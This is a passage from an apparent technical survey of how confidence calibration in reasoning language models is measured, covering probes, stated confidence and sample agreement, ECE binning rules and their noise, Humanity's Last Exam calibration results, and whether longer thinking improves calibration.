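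The probe mostly detects whether the model is able to answer a question. Among attempts at the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than counting how often each answer occurred. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 attempts on TriviaQA gave 77.8% accuracy with Qwen3-14B, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote, although at least one attempt was right on 87.9% of the questions.

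Probes don't always perform this well. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten trained estimators on six reasoning models, using questions from medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. The best average AUROC, 0.672, came from a model that read the text of the trace. The best ECE, 0.148, came from a different type of method, which modelled the structure of the trace. Xi and colleagues found that their probe's ranking carried over to MATH-500 but its calibration did not.

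Xi and colleagues didn't score sample agreement as a confidence number in that comparison. Del and colleagues compared it with stated confidence and found the reverse of the order for Qwen2.5. From eight attempts, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the majority answer. This average had an AUROC of 0.814 on mathematics, 0.783 on other STEM subjects and 0.726 on humanities, which is 0.01 to 0.03 higher than agreement. On law, agreement did better, with 0.668 against 0.594 for stated confidence.

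Several differences could explain the reversal. Del and colleagues used models that reason at length, averaged the stated confidence over attempts, and measured AUROC on the raw values. Ghosh and colleagues used small models that rarely varied their confidence. Del and colleagues' results are more relevant to reasoning models, and they show a small lead for stated confidence at equal compute.

### Scoring every reading on the same questions

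Every reading is missing for some answers, because a model may omit its confidence or write it in the wrong format, or a trace may run out of tokens. If each reading is scored on all the answers that have it, the scores cover different sets of questions. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the follow-up run had 1,166 test questions with stated confidence, 2,400 with a probe score and 2,451 with agreement. The ECE of agreement was 0.043 on all the questions that had it and 0.070 on the 842 shared questions. That change is nearly as large as the gap between agreement and stated confidence on the shared set.

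Traces without a usable confidence are rarely a random sample. On EntityQuestions, Qwen3-14B gave a usable confidence in 90.3% of its traces. Its accuracy over all traces was 26.7%, while the uncertainty term that Xi and colleagues report for the usable ones implies an accuracy of about 29%. The other traces must therefore have been right only about 3% of the time, and dropping them makes the model look more accurate than it is.

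Filling the gaps with a fixed number also causes bias, and the direction depends on the number. Xi and colleagues set missing confidence to 0, which suits answers that are nearly all wrong, and the ECE fell from 0.529 to 0.493 on EntityQuestions and from 0.661 to 0.545 on SimpleQA. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) instead counts a missing confidence as 100%, which would raise the ECE on EntityQuestions to roughly 0.57. If a model fails to follow the format, this choice, which most readers won't notice, can therefore lower or raise its ECE on EntityQuestions by about 0.04.

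Comparing methods only on questions that all of them can score avoids this problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this when comparing models on prediction-market questions, because different models fail to produce usable forecasts on different questions. It subtracts one model's squared error from the other's on each question and averages the differences, so a hard question counts equally against both. Xi and colleagues used a shared set of questions to repeat their comparison of stated confidence with models trained to state the probe's score, and the large gaps remained.

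A shared set also has a drawback, since the least reliable method determines which questions stay in. On NQ-open, the shared set for Qwen3-14B kept 690 of 1,000 questions. The 842 matched questions for Qwen2.5 are 28% of that study's 3,000 test questions. Such a set allows a fair comparison between methods, but the results may not hold for the questions it leaves out. Studies should therefore also report coverage, the share of answers for which a reading gives a number.

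Differences in coverage also affect comparisons between models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues removed about 6.5% of their outputs, mainly empty answers and repetition loops. This left 44,409 of 51,951 test answers for Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning and 50,792 for QwQ-32B, so the smaller model lost 15% of its test answers and the larger one 2%.

### What would show a common confidence

Two readings that both predict correctness will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. A better test is whether they correlate among wrong answers alone, on questions of similar difficulty. If stated confidence, agreement between samples and a probe were all high on some wrong answers and all low on others, they would have to share something beyond predicting correctness.

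Such a test must also allow for noise. A reading that varies from one attempt to the next can't correlate strongly with anything. Researchers can estimate this by repeating each reading and dividing the correlation between two readings, r_xy, by how well each one agrees with its own repetition:

corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

If two readings have a correlation of 0.3 and each has a correlation of only 0.5 with its own repetition, correcting for noise raises the 0.3 to 0.6. Del and colleagues find that the rank correlation between stated confidence and agreement rises as they draw more samples, and they describe the two as converging "toward a shared notion of uncertainty". Without the correction, this finding is hard to interpret, because averaging over more samples reduces noise and would raise the measured correlation even if the underlying relationship were fixed and modest.

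Their combined score, however, suggests that each reading contains something the other lacks. If both were noisy versions of one quantity, combining them should help less and less as the samples accumulate. The gain did shrink, but with eight attempts the combination still had an AUROC of 0.884 on mathematics, 0.07 above stated confidence alone, and it led by about 0.04 in the other domains. This isn't conclusive, because eight attempts leave some noise in both readings. Gani and colleagues also chose their three estimates of internal confidence because they thought each captures a different aspect of it.

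Interventions would be stronger evidence than correlations. Cheng and colleagues made a start with an activation direction that changed both the rate of backtracking and the tone of the proposals. The next step would be to check whether the same intervention moves stated confidence, answer-token confidence and agreement together. Xi and colleagues showed that a model can learn to state what a probe reads from its hidden states. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on traces relabelled with probe scores reduced its average ECE on the three unseen benchmarks from 0.542 to 0.113. Before fine-tuning, the model's stated confidence evidently made little use of the information in its hidden states.

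The clearest sign that the readings share something is that they all fail on the same errors. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU with the options in four different orders. When the model gave the same wrong answer every time, every confidence source they tested stayed high, with averages from 0.65 to 0.89, including 0.67 for the probe. Combining readings would therefore do little to catch these errors.

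## How the binning rule changes the calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer. It states 0.90 for 50 answers, of which 49 are right, and 1.00 for the other 50, of which 41 are right. With ten equal-width bins, 0.90 lies on the edge between the two highest bins, so the researcher needs a rule for which bin it goes into.

If each bin includes its lower edge, 0.90 and 1.00 share the top bin. That bin has an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, so ECE is 0.05. If each bin includes its upper edge, 0.90 goes into the ninth bin and 1.00 stays in the top bin. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 0.08 and 0.18, and ECE for the same answers is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.13.

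The model is underconfident at 0.90 and overconfident at 1.00, and these errors partly cancel when the two confidence levels share a bin. In general, merging two bins can never raise the expected calibration error (ECE). Here the ECE of 0.13, computed with separate bins, is the better description, because 18% of the answers given with confidence 1.00 are wrong and would mislead a user who trusted them.

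The edge rule matters because language models mostly give a few round numbers as their confidence, and many of those fall exactly on bin edges. Sample agreement from ten attempts has the same problem, since a rule that includes the lower edge puts shares of 0.9 and 1.0 in the same bin. Yoon and colleagues' ten confidence labels avoid this because each label counts as the midpoint of its range.

Some papers state their rule. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the upper edge in each bin and puts a confidence of exactly 0 in the lowest bin. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) prints its code, which follows the same rule. This rule gives 0.13 for the example.

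### How much error comes from noise

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test. Take a bin with n answers, each of which has a confidence of p and is right with probability p. The share of right answers will differ from p by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). This share is roughly normally distributed, and a normal variable lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. The expected gap in the bin is therefore

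0.80 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so a bin that does better than expected doesn't offset one that does worse. With N answers in B bins of equal size, n is N/B, and if p is similar in every bin the expected ECE is

0.80 × √(p(1 − p) × B/N)

With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy has an expected ECE of 0.07 on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and 0.03 on 1,000 questions. If its confidence values are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.0 instead, the figure for 198 questions falls only to 0.066. Because results vary from test to test, the model would have an ECE above 0.10 on about one in twenty tests of that size.

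The same reasoning gives the expected ECE for a model that overstates its confidence by the same amount in every bin. The table assumes 80% accuracy and ten equal-mass bins.

| True calibration error | Average ECE, 198 questions | Average ECE, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Noise matters little when the true error is large, because chance then rarely reverses the sign of a gap between confidence and accuracy. It matters most for well-calibrated models. On 198 questions, the measured errors of a perfectly calibrated model and one with a true error of 0.05 differ by only about 0.01 on average, so a test this small is hardly enough to distinguish them.

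Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern in simulations. They fitted smooth curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten image classifiers to create artificial models with a known true error. They drew 1,000 test sets from each and compared the measured error with the true one. With 200 answers, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidence values were distributed. Detecting a true error of 2% required more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. These figures are for the root-mean-square form of the error, but the problem is the same.

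To estimate the noise in a particular test, a researcher can keep the model's confidence values, simulate each answer as right with a probability equal to its confidence, compute ECE, and repeat this several hundred times. Khan and Misri did this for Laya, a small model that chooses among options its user defines, on 1,065 synthetic questions. On 25 yes/no questions, Laya's ECE was 0.154, but a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence values scored 0.195 or less in 95% of simulations. On 270 questions with twelve options, Laya's ECE was 0.225 and the simulated limit was only 0.036, so the miscalibration there is real. Although there were more questions with three to five options (681), their limit was higher (0.052) because Laya's confidence on the twelve-option questions was mostly close to 1, where p(1 − p) is small.

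These two larger groups also show that errors can cancel across question types. Laya was overconfident on the twelve-option questions and slightly underconfident on those with three to five options. Its ECE was 0.073 over all the questions, but the average of the ECEs for the four question groups was 0.143.

### Equal-width or equal-mass bins

Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins for all three binned estimators they tried. The image classifiers gave most of their answers a confidence near 1. With equal-width bins, most answers therefore fell in the top bin and very few in the lower ones, so the accuracy measured in those lower bins was mostly noise. Equal-mass bins had a smaller advantage for classifiers with more varied confidence values.

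When many answers have the same stated confidence, equal-mass bins have to split them, so ECE can depend on the order of the answers in the file. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.80 and 40 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated on these answers. With five equal-mass bins, ECE is 0 if each bin gets eight right answers and two wrong ones. If the file lists the right answers first, four bins have an accuracy of 1 and the last has 0, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. This is an extreme case, but any order related to difficulty, such as sorting by subject, can raise ECE. Keeping answers with the same confidence in one bin prevents this but makes the bins unequal in size.

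Equal-mass bins can also hide errors by pooling the few low-confidence answers that equal-width bins would separate. This may partly explain the lower values in the following comparison, in which Dai and Wang computed ECE with ten bins of each kind for two models on MMLU, on 0–100 and 0–20 confidence scales.

| Model and scale | Equal-width | Equal-mass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
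| GPT-5.2, 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

Dai and Wang take the smaller difference between the columns on the 0–20 scale as a sign that the models spread their confidence more evenly on it. But most of that scale's measured calibration gain on MMLU depends on the type of bin, which weakens their case for it. With equal-width bins, the 0–20 scale lowers ECE by 0.028 for GPT-5.2 and 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick. With equal-mass bins, it lowers ECE by only 0.003 for each, too little to distinguish from noise on 1,000 questions.

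### Other estimators

The choice of estimator also matters in the example with fifty answers at 0.90 confidence and fifty at 1.00. The table shows the result of each method in this subsection for those answers.

| Estimator | Result |
|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins, lower edge included | 0.05 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins, upper edge included | 0.13 |
| ECE, ten equal-mass bins | 0.13 |
| Sweep | 0.05 |
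| Root-mean-square error, one bin per value | 0.139 |
| Debiased root-mean-square error, one bin per value | 0.133 |
| SmoothECE | Between 0.05 and 0.13 |
| V-ECE | 0.13 if it finds the direction of both errors |

Roelofs and colleagues propose the sweep method, which chooses the number of equal-mass bins from the data. It starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy does not fall from any bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins that passed this test. In their simulations it had the lowest bias overall at small sample sizes. When they used it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers, they got the best method seven times, compared with three times using standard ECE.

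The method assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues argue that this should hold for models trained by maximum likelihood, but nothing guarantees it for confidence numbers that a language model writes. In the example, accuracy falls from 0.98 at a confidence of 0.90 to 0.82 at 1.00. This drop is the most serious fault in the model's confidence, but the method treats it as noise. Even two bins fail the test, so the method uses a single bin and returns a calibration error of 0.05.

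Root-mean-square (RMS) error squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares with the usual weights, and takes the square root. With the same bins, it is never lower than ECE, and it gives much more weight to a few large gaps. Suppose a model is right on 97% of its answers, whatever its confidence, and states a confidence of 0.97 for 90% of them and 0.20 for the other 10%. Its ECE is 0.077 and its RMS error is 0.24. RMS error therefore suits applications in which one very misleading confidence value does great harm, but the RMS error in one paper is not comparable with the ECE in another.

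Squared gaps also make it possible to subtract the noise. If a bin is perfectly calibrated, its squared gap is p(1 − p)/n on average. The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of this from each bin's squared gap:

(acc(b) − conf(b))² − acc(b) × (1 − acc(b)) / (n_b − 1)

For the 1.00 bin in the example, the corrected value is 0.0324 − 0.0030 = 0.0294. The correction removes the noise on average, but a sample can give a negative total, which has no real square root. It also fails for bins with a single answer. Roelofs and colleagues found that the corrected estimate had the lowest bias among the binned methods for perfectly calibrated models, but that its results varied more than those of the sweep.

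Smooth estimators replace the bins with a weighted average. At each confidence level, they average the difference between correctness and confidence over all the answers, giving more weight to answers with similar confidence. A tiny change in an answer's confidence then no longer moves it from one bin to another. SmoothECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, sets the width of the neighbourhood from the data. A wide neighbourhood lets the errors at 0.90 and 1.00 partly cancel, as they would in a shared bin, so SmoothECE measures something slightly different from the average gap at each exact confidence. A poorly chosen width can cause large bias. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, an earlier method based on density estimation had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones.

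Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, take a different approach, which is easiest to see by rewriting ECE as

ECE = (1/N) × Σ_j s_j × (z_j − c_j)

Here z_j is the correctness of answer j, c_j is its confidence, and s_j is +1 if its bin looks underconfident and −1 if it looks overconfident. The signs come from the same answers that the formula scores, so a chance deviation in either direction always adds to the total, which causes the upward bias.

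V-ECE chooses each answer's sign using other answers. It splits the data into folds and trains a model on all but one to predict accuracy from confidence. For each answer in the remaining fold, the sign is +1 if the predicted accuracy is above the stated confidence and −1 if it is below. V-ECE repeats this for every fold and averages the results, so it needs no bins. A wrong sign can only lower the expected total, so the estimate is on average at most the true error.

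In the example, V-ECE is 0.13 if the trained model correctly predicts underconfidence at 0.90 and overconfidence at 1.00. If it predicts overconfidence at both, it is wrong at 0.90 and the estimate is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. A low V-ECE from a small test may therefore mean only that there were too few answers to detect the miscalibration. Berta and colleagues report that V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators on tasks built from real classifiers with a known true error. They also prove that no estimator can be unbiased, even in the simplest case.

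Testing a recalibration on the same answers used to fit it can make the calibration error look too low. Khan and Misri recalibrated Laya with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. The average ECE over the question groups was 0.000 on the answers used for fitting and 0.108 on held-out answers.

### Whether the number of bins changes the conclusions

Dai and Wang write that ECE for GPT-5.2 on MMLU differs by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but their table shows a rise from 0.082 to 0.102, which is 24%. Another table, of results by dataset, gives 0.07 rather than 0.082 for the same model and questions, although the paper uses 10 bins by default. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its cause is clear. GPT-5.2's most common confidence values are 90, 95 and 100. If bins include their upper edge, 95 and 100 share a bin when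 there are 10 bins but not when there are 20.

The next table collects results from three studies. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared calibration in English and 14 other languages, using the probability of the chosen option letter. The Laya figures are averages over the four question groups, before and after Khan and Misri fitted a temperature to each group. A temperature is a constant that makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme.

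| Model and condition | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 0–100 scale | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| GPT-5.2, 0–20 scale | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| Llama 3, English | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3, other languages | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Laya, as released | 0.143 | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Laya, one temperature per group | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.090 |

The order within each pair is the same for every number of bins, and all three studies conclude that their findings are robust. Kong and colleagues report similar robustness for a method that recalibrates a chat model without labels by comparing it with its base model. They tested 8-billion-parameter models from three families on three benchmarks, and the chat models reasoned before they answered. The method lowered ECE with both equal-width and equal-mass bins at each of three bin counts, and it lowered SmoothECE in all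 nine settings.

These findings hold when the binning rule changes because the differences are large. Llama 3's ECE in other languages is about five times its English value, so a change of 0.01 cannot reverse the order. Smaller differences are less reliable. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of confidence readings, going from 15 bins to 10 changed the probe's ECE by 0.016, more than the 0.013 gap between the probe and stated confidence.

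A low ECE can also be largely noise, as in the English row. Llama 3 answered 61.2% of the 1,000 English questions correctly, and its ECE was 0.032 with five bins, 0.046 with ten and 0.061 with 25. For a perfectly calibrated model with this accuracy, the noise formula gives 0.028, 0.039 and 0.062. The formula overstates the noise somewhat, because it assumes that every bin is full and every question is equally hard. Even so, the data are only weak evidence that Llama 3 is miscalibrated in English, and its ECE rises with the number of bins about as much as noise would make it rise.

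In the row for other languages, average ECE falls from 0.231 to 0.228 when the number of equal-width bins rises from 10 to 20. Doubling the number splits every bin in two, which cannot lower ECE, so some answers or settings must have differed between the two calculations. The fall is too small to affect the comparison with English.

Kong and colleagues also measured how many labelled questions it takes to tell two models apart. They drew subsets of increasing size and found the smallest size at which the chat model had a higher ECE than its base model in at least 97.5% of the subsets. Fewer than 200 questions were enough in eight of the nine settings, and the ninth took 750. The chat models were far worse calibrated than the base models. For Qwen3-8B on a corrected version of MMLU, the chat model's ECE was 0.127 and the base model's was 0.031, and about 160 questions were enough. Telling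 apart two models whose ECEs differ by 0.01 or 0.02 would take many more.

### Accuracy and the error on Humanity's Last Exam

An overconfident model looks well calibrated on an easy benchmark because its ECE falls as its accuracy rises, even if its confidence values stay the same. A model that always states a confidence of 1.00 has an ECE of 0.04 if it is right 96% of the time and 0.92 if it is right 8% of the time. High accuracy also reduces the noise, since p(1 − p) shrinks as the accuracy p approaches 1.

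The best-known calibration figures for reasoning models come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), on which all the models compared below got most questions wrong. HLE uses RMS calibration error, not ECE. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (April 2025), by Han, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI, which runs a public HLE leaderboard, gives results for four OpenAI models. Their prompt asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and another model, o3-mini, extracts and grades the replies. For comparison, they replaced each model's confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100.

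| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | RMS error | RMS error, random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The error of o3 is less than half that of o1, but Han and colleagues don't conclude that o3's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Its stated confidence was spread almost evenly over the scale, its accuracy didn't visibly rise with its confidence, and its error was not significantly lower than that of random numbers. On a benchmark this hard, a model can lower its error just by giving lower confidence. If o3 had given every answer a confidence of 0.203, which was its accuracy, its error would have been zero.

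Han and colleagues then ran the same models on GSM8K, where each answered 96% to 97% of the questions correctly, and the order reversed. The RMS error was 0.03 for o4-mini and 0.04 for o3-mini and o1, but 0.24 for o3, which had an average confidence of only 84%. The two older models, o3-mini and o1, behaved much the same on both benchmarks, stating about 100% confidence on GSM8K and over 90% on HLE. The error therefore depends on whether a model's bias towards high or low confidence suits the difficulty of the benchmark, and a ranking on HLE alone mostly shows which models state low confidence.

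The wording of the prompt also affects the calibration error. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as state it, o3 did not write the explanations, but it stopped giving confidences below 50% on GSM8K. Its calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.09, and its accuracy stayed the same.

Some of the RMS errors reported for HLE are too low. RMS error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy over the same answers. For o1 that difference is 0.85, but the reported error is 0.83. For o3-mini the figures are 0.83 and 0.80, and for o4-mini 0.59 and 0.57. The random baselines are also too low: at o3's accuracy, evenly spread random confidences should give an RMS error of about 0.41, not 0.36. Both shortfalls would arise if the calculation left out the few per cent of answers with the highest confidence, but this is a guess, because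 Han and colleagues don't describe how the score groups answers. The shortfalls are too small to change the comparison between o1 and o3, but they matter when two models differ by a few points.

The figures also come from models that OpenAI has since replaced, so they don't show how well current models are calibrated. They are still good evidence of how the score behaves on very hard questions.

### What to report with a calibration error

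Readers can check a calibration error only if the paper specifies the score (ECE or RMS error), the number and type of bins, which bin an edge value belongs to, and how equal-mass bins handle tied values. For stated confidence, using one bin per distinct value avoids the edge problem. This works best when most values have many answers, since a bin with three answers adds mostly noise.

The number of questions and the accuracy together determine how much of the error could be noise. Some authors choose the number of bins based on the sample size. In one setting, Kong and colleagues used the cube root of the number of questions, rounded down, which gives 5 bins for 198 questions and 10 for 1,000. At 80% accuracy, this lowers the expected noise on 198 questions from 0.07 to 0.05.

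The calibration error also needs an interval, but the usual bootstrap tends to place it too high. The bootstrap resamples the observed answers with replacement and recomputes the error many times, and each resample adds noise to answers that already contain some. For Llama 3 in English, Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 0.046 and a 95% interval from 0.039 to 0.088. The estimate is close to the bottom of the interval, which can't include zero however well calibrated the model is. Comparing the measured error with the simulated error of a perfectly calibrated model, which Khan and Misri compute, shows much more directly whether there is any miscalibration to explain.

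A histogram of the confidence values shows when a score depends on one or two values, and it can expose mistakes. Zhou and colleagues report that Llama 3 answered 23.1% of the Chinese questions correctly. Its ECE was 0.419, the worst of any language, but its Brier score was one of the best. They attribute the mismatch to accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing and to confidence values clustered around 0.23. But if confidence and accuracy are both about 0.23 and most answers share a bin, ECE should be near zero. At least one of these figures or the explanation must be wrong, and a histogram for that language would probably show which.

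For stated confidence, the most useful thing to publish is a table with one row per distinct confidence value, listing the number of answers and how many were right. A reader could use it to recompute ECE under any binning rule. Models use so few different values that the table would usually fit on half a page.

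## Whether longer thinking improves calibration, and how the answer depends on the measurement

Developers can make a reasoning model think longer by raising its token budget or effort setting. This often makes the model more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether its confidence also becomes better calibrated.

Several studies report that longer thinking improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues found that stated confidence on factual questions became better calibrated as traces grew to their natural length, but extending finished traces with "Wait," brought no reliable gain. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning was associated with more cautious and better calibrated confidence on tasks with more than one valid solution. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), which asks models to forecast quantities as intervals, more reasoning effort also generally improved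 calibration.

Other studies report harm, no effect or mixed results. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning budgets made a model overconfident about climate and health statements. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that overconfidence on wrong answers grew with reasoning effort. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that ECE first falls and then rises as the budget grows. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which asks for intervals around health statistics, found that effort made no significant difference. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared models trained to reason and models without that training, and found that the result depended on the type of question.

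| Study and models | How thinking varied | Confidence reading | What counted as correct | Metric and bins | Result with more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, 32B open-weight models | Traces cut at eleven points | Stated, ten labels | The model's answer | ECE (ten bins), Brier, AUROC | Better on factual questions |
| *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* | Short against long reasoning | The model's final confidence | Share of valid solutions found | ECE | Better |
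| *QuantSightBench*, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | Effort setting | Width of an interval | True value inside the interval | Coverage | Better, little change for GPT-5.1 |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | Effort setting | Width of a 95% interval | True value inside the interval | Coverage | No significant change |
| Lacombe and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens | Predicted expert label | Match with the experts' label | Accuracy and average bias, no ECE | Worse at a few hundred tokens, then partial recovery |
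| Mei and colleagues, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Low, medium and high effort | Stated, 0 to 100 | The model's answer | ECE and largest bin gap, equal-width bins | Better on average, worse on SimpleQA |
| Hiremath and Hiremath, Llama-3.1-8B | Four prompts | Stated, 0 to 1 | The model's answer | ECE, ten equal-width bins | Unclear |
| Zeng and colleagues, 14B and 32B models and DeepSeek | Training, not budget | Stated, 0% to 100% | The model's answer | ECE with ten equal-width and ten equal-mass bins, AUROC | Better on reasoning tasks, mixed on facts |

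### Predicting the experts' label

Lacombe and colleagues used ClimateX, a set of 8,094 sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The scientists who write these reports label many statements from "low confidence" to "very high confidence", based on the evidence and how much experts agree. Lacombe and colleagues hid the labels of 300 test sentences and asked each model to guess them. They also tested models on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer groups by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

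The models were therefore predicting how sure the experts were, which differs from the probability that the model's own answer is right. Suppose the experts chose "low" and a model guesses "high". The study counts this as overconfidence, even if the model would have given its guess only a 30% chance of being right. If the model instead guesses "low" and is 99% sure, the guess is correct and 0.99 is a good confidence number. Lacombe and colleagues never asked the models how sure they were of their guesses, so their experiment doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense.

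It does show how thinking affects a judgement about evidence. With no thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 41.7% of the climate labels. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. On the cancer data, any thinking lowered accuracy, from 66.9% to about 62%. To measure bias, Lacombe and colleagues numbered the climate labels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts'. The model's average was 6% above the experts' without thinking and 21.3% above it with a budget of 384 tokens.

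These figures don't support the conclusion that overconfidence keeps getting worse as the budget grows, because the bias peaked at a few hundred tokens. The changes in accuracy are also small for a test of this size. The rise from 41.7% to 45.0% is ten sentences out of 300, and each percentage has a standard error of nearly three points. The budget is also only a ceiling, so if the model stopped well short of it on most sentences, the largest budgets were nearly the same condition.

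Average bias is a weak score because guesses that are too high cancel those that are too low. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B had a bias close to zero but matched only 41.1% and 33.9% of the labels.

Access to a search engine raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than thinking time. That may be true, but the IPCC reports are online, so a search could also have returned the original sentence with its label.

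### Accuracy, confidence and the mix of questions

The other studies of stated confidence do ask about the model's own answers. Their results are still hard to compare, because a longer budget can change the number of right answers, the confidence that the model states and the set of questions that it answers. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so on a fixed set of questions

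change in ECE = change in average confidence − change in accuracy

ECE can therefore fall while the model becomes more confident, if accuracy rises faster. Mei and colleagues' results are an example. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on five benchmarks at three levels of effort, using OpenAI's settings for o3-mini and token budgets of about the same size for Claude. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points, averaged over the two models. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence rose by about 5 points.

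On SimpleQA, where all the models were mostly wrong, deeper reasoning raised accuracy only slightly and ECE much more. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already high, neither changed much. Averaged over all five benchmarks, both accuracy and calibration improved. The abstract reports only that the models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", which is true for the hardest questions but not on average.

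The mix of questions can change ECE even if no individual answer changes. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), longer thinking led gpt-oss-20b to attempt more questions and make up more answers. In one trace, the model moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that year without finding any real evidence for it.

Suppose that a model with a small budget answers 60 of 100 questions and declines the rest. On those 60, its average confidence is 0.8 and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 0.20. With a larger budget, it gives the same 60 answers with the same confidence. It also answers the other 40, with an average confidence of 0.7, and gets 5% of them right. Its overconfidence rises to 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.38, entirely because of the 40 added answers.

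Formatting can also change the mix of questions. Mei and colleagues report that the share of usable responses fell as effort rose, especially on GPQA, where long derivations full of equations led models to ignore the answer format. The gains on GPQA may therefore come partly from losing some of the harder questions.

### Answers that stay wrong

Mei and colleagues also separately examined the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. They conclude that deeper reasoning reinforces models' mistakes and makes them more confident in their wrong answers.

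When every answer in a set is wrong, accuracy is 0 in every bin and ECE equals the average confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a large ECE on such a set, because 20% of its answers at 0.8 confidence should be wrong. A rise in ECE on wrong answers also doesn't show that calibration got worse. In the table's example, a model answers 100 questions twice, keeps all its earlier right answers and gives every answer the same confidence.

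| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 80 |
| Confidence in every answer | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| ECE, all 100 questions | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, the 20 questions wrong both times | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The model is perfectly calibrated at both levels, yet its ECE on the wrong answers rises by 30 points. Its confidence rose because thinking helped on many questions, but it didn't distinguish the questions the model still got wrong. Measuring ECE only on the right answers would be just as misleading, because the same model would look underconfident.

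The 7-point rise would be easier to interpret alongside the change in confidence on questions that o3-mini got right every time. If confidence rose by 7 points there too, thinking made the model more confident whether it was right or wrong. If it rose by less, the model became worse at telling its mistakes from its right answers. Mei and colleagues don't make this comparison, and they report no AUROC.

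Their explanation also goes beyond their data. They suggest that the model's token distribution collapses towards its most likely path, but they had no access to these models' token probabilities, which is why they used stated confidence.

### Letting a second pass judge the trace

Mei and colleagues also tried to correct overconfidence with a second pass, which they call introspective uncertainty quantification. A model first answers a question and gives its confidence. In a new session, the model receives the question, the reasoning and the answer, with the note that they come from "the first model", and states how likely the answer is to be right. It may not change the answer. They tried three prompts:

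- a neutral one that asks the model to think about the reasoning
- one that asks it to find flaws and includes the earlier confidence
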